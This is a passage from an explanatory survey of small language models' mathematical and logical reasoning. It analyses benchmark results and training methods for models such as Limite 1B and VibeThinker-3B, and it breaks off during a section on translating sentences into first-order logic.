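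They first fine-tuned the small model on solutions of this kind, then used reinforcement learning. It received one reward if its equations led to the right answer and another that grew as they became more similar to the reference equations. These are the GSM8K scores for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Eight examples with chain of thought | 42.4% |
| Eight examples with programs | 35.5% |
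| AbstRaL, with the large model and SymPy | 46.7% |
| AbstRaL, with the small model doing every stage | 46.1% |
| AbstRaL, writing equations without explanation | 28.7% |

Asking the model for programs instead of chain of thought lowered its score by about seven points. The computer made no arithmetic mistakes, but the model was evidently worse at writing solutions in code than in words when it had only the examples in the prompt to learn from. Liu and colleagues trained their models on millions of examples, which probably explains why programs worked so well for those models.

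The more informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows, where the score fell by only 0.6 points without SymPy and the large model. Once this model could write its steps, its own arithmetic on school problems was nearly good enough. In the last row, SymPy did all the calculation, but the model still lost 18 points when it had to write equations without any words around them. The words must have helped it find the right equations, which is evidence against the view that chain of thought mainly helps with calculation.

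A computer helps more on other kinds of problem. *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework that lets small models write and run code. On an easy set of maths problems, the framework raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 36.0% to 73.7%, and a 3-billion-parameter one from 42.1% to 81.7%. On a hard set, the two models improved from 2.9% to 7.9% and from 7.3% to 21.7%. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 58.9% on the hard set with the same framework. The interpreter runs a program equally well whichever model wrote it, so the remaining gap comes from how well the models write programs and decide when to use them. How the framework handles the model also matters, because with three rival frameworks the smallest model scored lower on the hard set than it did unaided.

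*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) found a similarly mixed pattern after training small models to imitate a larger one that uses code. Its models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters improved on AIME, on OlymMATH (another set of competition problems), and on school problems with unusual or many-digit numbers. But they did worse on MATH-500 than models trained on ordinary chains of thought. The paper suggests this is because the Qwen2.5 models had already been trained heavily on mathematics written in that style.

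### Making the wording easier instead

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is inefficient when a small model has to learn to handle many wordings while also learning to reason. If many wordings could be reduced to one standard form, the model would have fewer distinct problems to learn.

They support this with a theorem about a simplified learner. It repeatedly receives one of |Q| distinct problems, chooses one of |A| possible responses and gets a reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best response. After T attempts, the regret is at most of the order of

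√(|Q| × |A| × T × ln T).

If standard wording cuts the number of distinct problems to a quarter, it halves the bound. But this learner treats every problem as unrelated to the others. A language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one wording can already improve its answers to another. The theorem shows why fewer wordings might help, but not how much they help a real model.

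The training method has three steps.

A separate model with three billion parameters, the mapper, rewrites each training problem more clearly. The small model, whose parameters stay fixed at this stage, attempts the new version several times. Reinforcement learning rewards the mapper according to how often those attempts succeed and penalises it if the rewritten problem gives away part of the solution. Wang and colleagues also sort the problems into 32 groups and train a special token for each group to steer the mapper towards a more uniform style.

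**Self-distillation.** The small model solves the rewritten problems, and the researchers keep its correct solutions. They then train it to give the same solution when it sees the original wording. In effect, the model is its own teacher, with the advantage of an easier text. For each token of the solution, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − λ) × (−log p_s) + λ × KL(p_t ‖ p_s).

Here p_s stands for the model's probabilities given the original wording, and p_t for its probabilities given the rewritten one. The first term makes the correct solution more likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The weight λ was 0.2 for the smallest model. After this step, the small model no longer needs the mapper.

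**Reinforcement learning with checkable answers.** The small model practises on the problems in their original wording. The researchers can then repeat all three steps.

One example shows the kind of error the mapper is meant to correct. A concert ticket costs $40, and Mr Benson buys 12 with "a 5% discount for every ticket bought that exceeds 10". The half-billion-parameter model also applied the discount to the first ten tickets and answered $418. After the mapper changed the phrase to "a 5% discount on each ticket beyond the 10th ticket", the model correctly calculated $400 for the first ten tickets and $76 for the other two. In this case, the wording does seem to have caused the error.

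Wang and colleagues trained their models only on GSM8K and averaged the scores on six tests. Five of these test maths, including SVAMP, MATH-500 and a corrected version of the GSM8K test. The sixth, LogiQA, has multiple-choice logic questions. They always prompted the models for step-by-step solutions.

| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9% | 15.5% | 52.6% |
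| Rewriting at test time, small model unchanged | 39.0% | 26.3% | 50.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 40.3% | 35.4% | 57.0% |
| DURIT, one round | 42.6% | 39.3% | 58.0% |

DURIT added 6.7 points for the smallest model, but reinforcement learning alone could provide 4.4 of those points. A second round raised the average only slightly, to 43.0%.

### How much of the gain comes from better reading

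The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the half-billion-parameter model. Its average score fell from 42.6% to 41.3% without the group tokens, 41.7% without the divergence term, 40.1% without direct training on the correct solutions and 40.5% without reinforcement learning. The last figure is doubtful because all six scores behind it are identical to those of a rival method in which the mapper acts as the teacher. The researchers may have reported the same run twice.

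None of these experiments removes only the rewriting. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the original, unrewritten problems gave 40.5%, and reinforcement learning alone gave 40.3%. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning might give more than either, but Wang and colleagues do not report that combination. Some of DURIT's advantage could therefore come from its two stages of training and not from clearer wording. The differences are also small. With tests of this size, the choice of problems alone gives each average a standard error of about one point, and the researchers used a single random seed.

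The second row of the table is the most direct test of the comprehension explanation, because it changes only the wording and not the solver. On the corrected GSM8K test, rewriting raised the half-billion-parameter model's score from 45.7% to 47.2%, while the 1.5-billion model's score fell from 72.5% to 70.6%. On SVAMP, where Patel and colleagues made the wording deliberately tricky, the larger model improved from 73.0% to 80.0%. Clearer wording can help a good deal when the wording is the difficulty, but difficult wording was apparently not the usual reason for failure on ordinary school problems. A three-billion-parameter mapper may also lose or distort information, so perfect rewriting might help more.

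The Llama model's larger rise, from 15.5% to 39.3%, is probably mostly due to answer format. The prompt required the final answer inside a LaTeX box command. Before training, the model scored 30.5% on the corrected GSM8K test but only 5.8% on MAWPS, which is easier. On LogiQA it scored 1.5%, although each question has four options and guessing would give about 25%. Poor reasoning alone can't explain a score that far below chance, so the model must often have given its answer in a form that the marking program did not accept.

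MAWPS, SVAMP and LogiQA, the three tests with suspiciously low starting scores, account for 82% of the total gain. The gains were 3.4 points on MATH-500 and 2.4 points on problems from the Chinese university entrance exam. Reinforcement learning alone is a fairer comparison for DURIT, because both give the model practice at the format. On the five maths tests, the Llama model averaged 43.0% with DURIT and 41.6% with reinforcement learning alone.

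Wang and colleagues also claim that DURIT makes reasoning more robust. They compared scores on 100 GSM8K problems with scores on GSM-Symbolic, which gives the same problems new names and numbers. The Llama model's results support the claim. When trained with DURIT, it scored 44.0% on the GSM8K problems and 40.8% on GSM-Symbolic. When trained with reinforcement learning alone, it scored 44.0% and 35.8%.

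The Qwen results support it less clearly. The half-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% on the changed problems with DURIT and 42.9% with reinforcement learning alone, and its relative drop was smallest before any training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 64.0% to 66.7%, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence of strong robustness. But it had scored 67.0% on the original problems before training, so part of the apparent improvement comes from a low starting point. Two rival methods scored about 68% on the changed problems.

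### Whether the two diagnoses conflict

The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different conditions. Cheng and colleagues attribute errors to calculation when a model has to answer at once. Wang and colleagues always let their models write out the steps, which raised calculation scores by 58.7 points in Cheng and colleagues' results. Written steps may therefore have removed most of the calculation errors before DURIT had any effect, leaving a larger share of formulation errors. The SVAMP results for the one- and three-billion-parameter Llama models fit this explanation, since those models often scored lower on formulation than on calculation when the arithmetic was a single operation.

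The groups also mean different things by "understanding" a problem. In Cheng and colleagues' test, a correct formulation includes the choice of operations and their order. DURIT's mapper changes the sentences but leaves that choice to the small model. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Melanie sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at one house, two more at the next and half of what remains at a third house, and has five left. Before DURIT training, the half-billion-parameter model began by taking a third of the five. Afterwards, it called the starting number x, reached x/3 − 1 = 5 and answered 18. Its method had improved, but it isn't obvious that the wording contributed to its earlier mistake.

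That model's main difficulty was probably working out which operations a problem requires and in what order, rather than understanding the language or doing the arithmetic. It solves somewhat under half of GSM8K problems with written steps. Clearer wording added 1.5 points, and in Gao and colleagues' version of the same model, the large model and SymPy together added 0.6. These gains can't be added up exactly, because they come from different set-ups and neither kind of help was perfect, but more than half of the problems remained unsolved in both cases. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that even a model with 125 million parameters can learn to choose and order the operations for school problems if it sees enough examples of the same kind.

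## Competition problems solved by models of one to three billion parameters

A school word problem needs a few operations in the right order, but the method for a competition problem is rarely obvious, so a solver usually has to try an approach, notice that it fails and try another. Small models can now do this well enough to solve almost every AIME problem. Limite 1B, the one-billion-parameter model from Prignano and colleagues at the company Paradigma, scores 94.0% on AIME 2026. Xu and colleagues, at Sina Weibo, report 94.3% for the three-billion-parameter VibeThinker-3B. In an independent check, Prignano and colleagues ran VibeThinker-3B and got 93.9%.

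### Scores beside those of larger models

The table shows pass@1 on four tests. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and BeyondAIME and the Apex Shortlist are collections of harder problems. Prignano and colleagues averaged scores over 32 attempts per problem for the first six models. They took the scores for the last two models from a public leaderboard or the model makers' documents.

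| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | BeyondAIME | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | 1 billion | 94.0% | 83.6% | 74.3% | 50.8% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 70.9% | 47.3% | 48.1% | 10.8% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2 billion | 90.2% | 67.8% | 60.6% | 26.9% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 93.9% | 79.0% | 72.0% | 46.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 69.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 13.2% |
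| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 89.2% | 77.1% | 71.0% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7% | 86.4% | not given | 66.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 753 billion | 99.2% | 92.5% | not given | 68.1% |

VibeThinker-1.5B came out in November 2025. Ten months later, Limite scored 23 points higher on AIME 2026 with fewer parameters. Limite also beats a 31-billion-parameter model on all four tests. Evidently, a model's size is a poor guide to its score here unless we also know how it was trained.

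Both models score close to full marks on AIME, though, so the gap between their scores can only be small. GLM 5.2 fails 0.8% of the time and Limite 6.0%, about seven times as often. On the Apex Shortlist, where no model comes near full marks, GLM 5.2 leads by 17 points.

Small differences between reported scores mean little. Xu and colleagues report a score of 84.0% for Qwen3.5-4B on AIME 2026, while Prignano and colleagues report 89.7%, which is a statistical estimate rather than a result from running the model. Both groups filtered test questions out of their training data, though such filters can miss some.

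Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters* (2026) covers a newer model from December, with 4.17 billion parameters in total. It scores 15 on the firm's general index of ability, ahead of a 15-billion-parameter model on 11. Limite and VibeThinker-3B may no longer be the best of their size, but the index doesn't show how the newer model would do on AIME.

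Lucky guesses are very rare on AIME, so given these scores, Limite can have misread the question in at most about 6% of its attempts. But AIME questions are short and already in mathematical language, so they require much less reading than the stories about drones and energy systems that Cao and colleagues wrote.

### From pretraining to filtered solutions

Prignano and colleagues trained Limite in six steps:

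1. Start from a new model and train it to predict the next token in 237 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.
2. Distil VibeThinker-3B into it, using 5.5 million of that model's solutions.
3. Show it pairs of answers, one from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion model, and make the larger model's answer relatively more likely.
4. Run reinforcement learning with checkable answers twice.
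5. Fine-tune it briefly on new problems from the areas where it is weakest, with solutions from larger Qwen models and from Limite itself.
6. Run reinforcement learning a third time, with a more precise way of assigning credit.

The text in the first step is 46% problems with solutions, 35% filtered web pages, and 19% machine-written textbooks, lecture notes and lessons. Prignano and colleagues wanted as little non-mathematical content as possible, but they included the web pages partly to provide enough variety of language for the model to understand problems in different styles.

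The model is also unusually deep for its size, with 48 layers, because the researchers guessed that hard mathematics benefits from more operations in sequence.

In the second step, Limite learns the probabilities that VibeThinker-3B gave to its 32 most likely choices at each token. The researchers checked whether each solution reached the known answer. Known answers are sometimes wrong, so another model reviewed the solutions that failed this check, without seeing the known answer. This kept 18% of the tokens that the check would have removed. The researchers also threw out solutions in which VibeThinker-3B gave up and guessed, which they found by searching for phrases such as "given the time constraints".

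Limite beats its teacher on four of the seven tests that Prignano and colleagues ran, and ties it on AIME 2026. Its skill comes partly from the later training steps, which used larger models' solutions and Limite's own practice.

Xu and colleagues started instead from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model for programming. They gathered problems with trustworthy answers and had strong teacher models solve each one several times. They also generated new problems from these and treated the teachers' most common answer to each as correct. They kept several different solutions to the same problem so that the model would have more than one approach to draw on later.

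They fine-tuned the model on this whole collection, then on only the hard problems in it. These had solutions at least 5,000 tokens long, and VibeThinker-1.5B had failed them in at least six of eight attempts. During fine-tuning they saved copies of the model and, for each subject, chose the copy that found the most valid solutions over many attempts, even if another copy had a better pass@1. They then merged the chosen copies into one model by combining their parameters.

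Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics, then programming, then science. The model then learned from its own best solutions from each stage, and a final round of training taught it to follow instructions. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that there are no controlled tests of every stage, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

More modest results may not require a base model specialised in mathematics or programming. Liquid AI's *LFM-1B-Math* describes a general chat model with 1.3 billion parameters and no special mathematical pretraining. The model averaged 0.0% on AIME 2025 before distillation and 36.3% after three passes through about 4.5 million worked solutions in mathematics and science. That is far below Limite's 90.2% on the same test, but the gap can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because Limite also had a better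 teacher and more stages of training.

### What a group of eight attempts teaches

Reinforcement learning needs a way to decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt. In Limite's first two runs, the model makes G = 8 attempts at a problem. Attempt i gets a reward R_i of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_G) / G.

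Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 2 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25 = 3, which is a rough measure of how much training on this problem changes the model.

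| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

If a fraction p of the attempts are right, the total is 2Gp(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. When all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from them and the computation is wasted. This happens in fewer than 1% of groups (0.5^8 + 0.5^8) for a problem the model solves half the time, and in about 66% for one it solves 5% of the time.

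Prignano and colleagues therefore measured how often the current model solved each problem and favoured those near 50%. Xu and colleagues went further and multiplied the advantages by a weight,

w = exp(−γ × D),

where D measures how far the group's success rate is from one half and γ is a positive constant. The weight is 1 at a success rate of one half and falls on either side.

The total push isn't the same as the amount learned. A lone success among eight attempts has the largest advantage of any correct attempt in the table, and it may contain an idea that the model rarely uses. But finding such successes takes many attempts.

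This kind of training also needs many problems of about the right difficulty, with answers known to be correct. Prignano and colleagues had a language model write each new problem together with a program that solves it, then ran the program separately and kept the problem only if the output matched the stated answer. Another generator, which used less compute, filled in templates with new numbers, synonyms and alternative phrasings.

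The formula gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so one mistake near the end of a long and otherwise good solution counts against all of it. For the third run, the researchers trained a critic, a copy of the model that estimates how likely an unfinished solution is to end correctly. Training then compares the final result mainly with this running estimate instead of the group's average. If a solution has already gone wrong and the critic gives it a 10% chance, the tokens after that point receive only a small penalty when it fails.

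### What each stage added to Limite

Limite's base model solved 16.9% of AIME 2026 when prompted to think first. After distillation, it solved 81.7%. This is by far the largest gain, but part of it came from a higher token limit, since the base model was tested with only about 8,000 tokens per answer.

The next table shows results on two of the tests for the remaining stages, with two limits on answer length for each test. The last column gives the average length of an AIME answer under the higher limit.

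| After this stage | AIME 2026, 61,000 tokens | AIME 2026, 127,000 tokens | BeyondAIME, 61,000 tokens | BeyondAIME, 127,000 tokens | Tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 81.7% | 81.8% | 57.2% | 59.4% | 24,219 |
| Pairs of answers | 83.5% | 91.3% | 52.3% | 66.0% | 32,800 |
| First reinforcement run | 87.5% | 88.5% | 65.3% | 66.0% | 19,502 |
| Second reinforcement run | 87.4% | 87.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 18,376 |
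| Fine-tuning on weak areas | about 90.4% | 91.4% | about 67.8% | 72.4% | 21,121 |
| Third reinforcement run | not given | 94.0% | not given | 74.3% | 29,863 |

Which training stage seems to help depends on the token limit. The first reinforcement run seems to add 13 points on BeyondAIME when the limit is 61,000 tokens, but at 127,000 it adds nothing, and the AIME score falls by almost three points. Training on pairs of answers had already made the model better but also much wordier, so many of its solutions ran out of tokens. The first reinforcement run mostly taught it to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. The servers were also under different loads in the two sets of tests, but that probably doesn't explain a pattern this large.

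The second run added almost nothing. Prignano and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning in their setting mainly strengthens what a model can already do, so they then went back to worked solutions. The fine-tuning on weak areas added 8.6 points on HMMT February 2026 under the higher limit. The third run added another 2.8 points there and 7.4 on the Apex Shortlist in only 59 updates. The researchers credit both the better starting point and the critic, but did not test the two separately.

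Training Limite took an estimated 1.71 × 10^21 arithmetic operations, between a tenth and a thousandth of what went into the models that match it on AIME. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning. It also leaves out the computation that produced the larger teacher models, which are part of the reason a small model like this needs so little.

### Long answers in place of a large model

Limite writes an average of about 30,000 tokens for each AIME problem, or roughly forty pages. The average is about 44,000 for HMMT February 2026 and 75,000 for the Apex Shortlist. The answer is a single number, so nearly all of the text is working, in which a model can try cases, check results and abandon bad ideas.

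A small model makes up for its size by writing more tokens, because each one brings another pass through its layers. Each pass also takes less compute than in a large model, so 30,000 tokens from a one-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as 1,000 tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model. The small model is still slower than this comparison suggests, because it has to write its tokens one after another.

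Larger reasoning models also write long solutions. On Artificial Analysis's general index, however, Nanbeige4.3-3B used 121,000 tokens per task, compared with 84,000 for a slightly weaker model with 15 billion parameters.

Without the room to write, small models lose much of their skill. Liquid AI tested several models from 2025 with limits of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens:

| Model | AIME 2025, 32,000 tokens | AIME 2025, 4,000 tokens | MATH-500, 32,000 tokens | MATH-500, 4,000 tokens |
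|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3% | 3.2% | 89.6% | 52.9% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 50.9% | 14.6% | 89.8% | 66.8% |
| LFM-1.3B-Distill | 36.3% | 15.7% | 87.5% | 69.8% |
| LFM-1.3B-Math | 34.1% | 25.2% | 84.3% | 79.5% |

The last two rows show the same model before and after it was trained to give shorter answers. Liquid AI first tried fine-tuning on solutions that stopped at about 3,000 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the scores under the 4,000-token limit did not improve. Reinforcement learning worked better. It rewarded shorter correct answers more than longer correct answers to the same problem, and when the model used up its reasoning budget, it had to answer from the reasoning it had done so far. The AIME score rose by 9.5 points under the 4,000-token limit and fell by about two points under the 32,000-token limit. Some of the original length was therefore unnecessary,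 but even the trained model solved more problems with 32,000 tokens than with 4,000, so the rest of the length was useful.

Xu and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B a milder version of the same training. Correct answers to the same problem gain or lose at most 0.2 in reward depending on their length, so a long correct answer still earns at least 0.8, while a wrong one earns 0. They also found that with a tight token limit early in training, the model learned to cut its reasoning short and did not fully recover when they raised the limit, so they allowed it 64,000 tokens from the start.

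A very small model may fail because it never stops reasoning. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which gets stuck in loops when it reasons. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished its reasoning on only one or two of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and scored 15.4%. Syed then fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 of its roughly 800 million parameters, using the model's own correct answers to other problems. This took between two and nine minutes on one graphics processor and raised the score to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Changing 1,398 randomly chosen parameters gave a score of 16.3%.

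Such a tiny edit, with no outside solutions to learn from, can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. Most of the additional problems it got right must have been ones it could already solve if it reached an answer. A model's score can therefore understate its mathematical ability for reasons unrelated to understanding or solving the question.

### How reliable a score of 94% is

An average of 94% doesn't mean that a model will solve any given problem 94% of the time. AIME 2026 has 30 problems, and quite different patterns give the same average. The table shows three invented ones. If attempts are independent, we can work out the chance that a model gets all 30 right in one sitting, and how much its score should vary from one run to the next. For success rates p_1 to p_30 and 32 runs, the standard error of the average is

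√(p_1(1 − p_1) + ... + p_30(1 − p_30)) / (30 × √32).

| Success rates on the 30 problems | Average | All 30 right in one run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% on every problem | 94% | 16% | 0.77 points |
| 28 always, one 20% of the time, one never | 94% | 0% | 0.24 points |
| 23 always, six 85% of the time, one 10% of the time | 94% | 4% | 0.54 points |

Prignano and colleagues report a standard error of 0.54 points for Limite's score, but no success rates for individual problems. The standard error would be higher if Limite were equally likely to fail any problem, and lower if it always solved or always failed each one. The pattern in the bottom row fits the reported figure, but so do others, such as 24 problems that the model always solves, four that it solves 90% of the time and two that it solves 30% of the time. Limite probably solves most of the problems reliably, fails several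 occasionally and does poorly on one or two.

If a model solves a problem 85% of the time, running it several times and taking the most common answer will nearly always give the right one, but if it succeeds only 10% of the time, the most common answer may well be wrong.

Xu and colleagues use a more elaborate vote. VibeThinker-3B writes 32 solutions to a problem, picks out five key claims from each, and tries to confirm or refute every claim. Each solution's weight is the fraction of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power. The weight is 1 if all five pass, about 0.33 (0.8^5) if four pass, and about 0.08 if three pass. The weights of solutions that reach the same answer are added together, and the answer with the greatest total wins.

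Xu and colleagues' method, which includes checking claims, raises the AIME 2026 score from 94.3% to 97.1%, so the model must already have been writing correct solutions to some problems it often failed. Raschka would treat the two scores separately because the higher one needs so much more computation. Xu and colleagues do not compare their method with a plain majority vote, so it isn't clear how much checking claims adds.

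Xu and colleagues ran VibeThinker-3B on eight recent programming contests from the website LeetCode. It made four attempts at each contest's four problems, and 123 of its 128 programs passed every test. In six contests all 16 programs passed, in one 15 did, and in one only 12. Seven of the other 13 models in the comparison also scored exactly 12 in the contest with 12. Most likely, all eight models failed the same problem on all four attempts. The single failure in the contest with 15 was different, because VibeThinker-3B solved that problem on its other three attempts.

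Limite and VibeThinker-3B solve olympiad-style problems, but I know of no repeated tests of whether they answer easy questions consistently.

The closest evidence is from *EasyMath* (Karki, Kamphuis and Frey, 2025), which tested three older models ten times each on everyday questions, such as how long it takes to drive 180 miles at 60 miles an hour. The scores it lists for single runs are all whole multiples of 1/370, which implies 370 questions. The last column below shows how much each score would have varied if the model had had the same chance of getting each question right.

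| Model | Average score | Variation between runs (standard deviation) | Variation if all questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 24.1% | 1.71 points | 2.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.1% | 1.11 points | 2.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.8% | 0.30 points | 1.5 points |

Karki and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent. A comparison with the last column shows that Gemma is also consistent in its mistakes. Its score varies so little that it must get nearly the same 9% of questions wrong every time, so asking again would seldom help. The smallest model's results depend much more on chance. The three models were trained differently, so size may not be the only reason their consistency differs.

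### Whether reasoning takes less room than knowledge

Xu and colleagues explain their results with the conjecture mentioned earlier, that checkable reasoning fits into few parameters while knowledge does not. They call it the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. If it is right, a small model should score close to a large one on tests of checkable reasoning and well below it on tests of knowledge. The table compares the scores that Xu and colleagues list for VibeThinker-3B and Gemini 3 Pro. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, LiveCodeBench and OJBench test programming, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

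| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Gemini 3 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3% | 91.7% | +2.6 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4% | 83.1% | −6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2% | 87.4% | −7.2 |
| OJBench | 38.6% | 58.8% | −20.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2% | 91.9% | −21.7 |

The hypothesis predicts the gap on GPQA-Diamond. The voting method added up to six points on the mathematics tests but only 2.7 here, as one would expect if the model lacks facts rather than time to reason. OJBench fits the hypothesis badly, because VibeThinker-3B trails there by almost as much as on GPQA-Diamond, even though a program can check every answer. Difficulty seems to matter as well as knowledge, and the near-tie on AIME may be partly because AIME has become easy for strong models.

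GPQA-Diamond is also an imperfect measure of how much a model can store. A larger model can hold more facts, but how much of that capacity it uses depends on its training. Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2% on GPQA-Diamond, six points above VibeThinker-3B, but scores ten points below it on AIME 2026. The two models are close in size, so the difference probably comes mostly from their training data. Artificial Analysis reports a similar result on a test of factual knowledge, where Nanbeige4.3-3B answers 19% of the questions correctly and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answers 17%.

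The ArXivMath results support the hypothesis less clearly. The benchmark's questions come from recent research papers and have answers that a program can check. Limite scores 25.1%, VibeThinker-3B 29.8%, Gemma-4-31B 35.8% and GLM 5.2 56.7%. The small models may score lower because research problems rely on definitions and theorems they have never stored, which would support the hypothesis. Prignano and colleagues say that Limite may struggle with knowledge of the literature. But the problems may also need harder reasoning, which would count against the hypothesis. The Apex Shortlist suggests this second explanation, because its problems are in the style of competitions and Limite still scores 17 points below GLM 5.2.

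Settling the question would require training models of several sizes on the same data and comparing how fast each ability grows with size. The two VibeThinker models don't allow this comparison because the larger one also had better data and more training stages. The evidence so far supports the weaker claim that one to three billion parameters are enough for most AIME-level problems, while larger models keep a clear lead on the hardest checkable problems and on broad knowledge.

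Limite also shows that a small model can lose other abilities when its makers concentrate on mathematics. Asked to explain photosynthesis in simple terms, it began to describe a cell that divides into two cells, each of which can divide again. The model seems to have mistaken the request for the start of a problem about doubling. Prignano and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a weakness, and they don't say how often such failures happen.

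They compare the photosynthesis question with a problem that Limite solved, whose wording is far more complicated. Calvin moves a pawn around a board of 2025 by 2025 squares, alternating between steps of length a and b, and the problem asks how many pairs (a, b) let the pawn visit every square exactly once. Limite determined that a and b must be equal and share no factor with 2025, and gave the correct answer, 1,080. Limite can evidently follow difficult language when it describes mathematics, so its reading ability is as specialised as its ability to solve problems.

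VibeThinker-3B, which was also trained in general conversation and instruction following, scores 93.4% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. It can do this as well as solve mathematics problems, so Limite's narrowness is probably due more to its training than to its size.

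## Logic problems: translating sentences and drawing the conclusion

A small model has to do everything itself on AIME, but on logic problems it can translate the sentences into first-order logic and leave the deduction to a solver, just as it can write a program and leave the arithmetic to Python. Its score then depends almost entirely on the translation. Without a solver, the model also has to draw the conclusion, so comparing results from the two set-ups helps to separate its ability to read the problem from its ability to deduce the answer.

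### From sentences to formulas

Most work of this kind builds on two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, which use large language models as translators. LINC translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic and passes them to a theorem prover. Logic-LM works with several formal languages and solvers. When a solver rejects a translation, Logic-LM sends the error message back to the language model, which tries again to correct it.

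Take a rule from an example that Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026) use in *NL2Logic*: "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine." Add that Rina is not dependent on caffeine, and ask whether Rina regularly drinks coffee. The procedure is:

1. Choose the predicates. Drink(x) means that x regularly drinks coffee, and Dependent(x) means that x is dependent on caffeine.
2. Write the premises: ∀x (Drink(x) → Dependent(x)) and ¬Dependent(rina).
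3. Write the conclusion to test: Drink(rina).
4. The solver adds the opposite of the conclusion, ¬Drink(rina), to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Finding one would prove the conclusion true. Here there is none.
5. The solver then adds the conclusion itself. If Rina drinks coffee, the first premise makes her dependent on caffeine, which contradicts the second. The conclusion is therefore false.

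If neither search finds a contradiction, the answer is "uncertain".

Suppose the model had written Drink(x, coffee) in the rule but Drink(rina) in the conclusion. The predicate would then have two arguments in the rule and one in the conclusion, which is a syntax error, and the solver would reject the translation. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists other common syntax errors, such as a variable without a quantifier, an unmatched bracket, or a symbol like ≥ that the solver does not recognise.

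An error of meaning, such as the reversed sentence about glazed tiles, gets past the solver because the formula is still valid. One of Putra and colleagues' own illustrations seems to contain such an error. In the sentence, Rina either is a student and does not know that caffeine is a drug, or is not a student and does know. The printed formula is

(Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina)).

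This translation wrongly pairs being a student with being aware that caffeine is a drug. If another premise states that Rina is a student, a solver will conclude that she knows caffeine is a drug, but the original sentence implies that she doesn't.

Inconsistent names cause a less obvious error. If a model writes Drink in the premise and DrinksCoffee in the conclusion, the solver treats them as unrelated predicates and will probably return "uncertain". To prevent this, many systems have the model list its predicates before it writes any formulas.

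### Training small models to translate

Thatikonda and colleagues tested four models with three to four billion parameters. Formal translations are scarce, so they had GPT-4o translate 15,000 ProofWriter problems and filtered out the bad translations. They then fine-tuned the small models on the remaining translations and FOLIO's smaller set of human-written ones. Before fine-tuning, they tested each model with five worked examples in its prompt. Prover9 drew the conclusions before and after fine-tuning, so the gains come from better translation. A translation that Prover9 could not run counted as a wrong answer.

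| Model | ProofWriter, before | ProofWriter, after | FOLIO, before | FOLIO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.3% | 96.8% | 33.0% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.7% | 97.8% | 28.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.5% | 93.3% | 19.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 92.8% | 3.4% | 40.4% |

The small models now translate ProofWriter's program-generated sentences almost perfectly, but all four end up between 30% and 41% on FOLIO's human-written ones.

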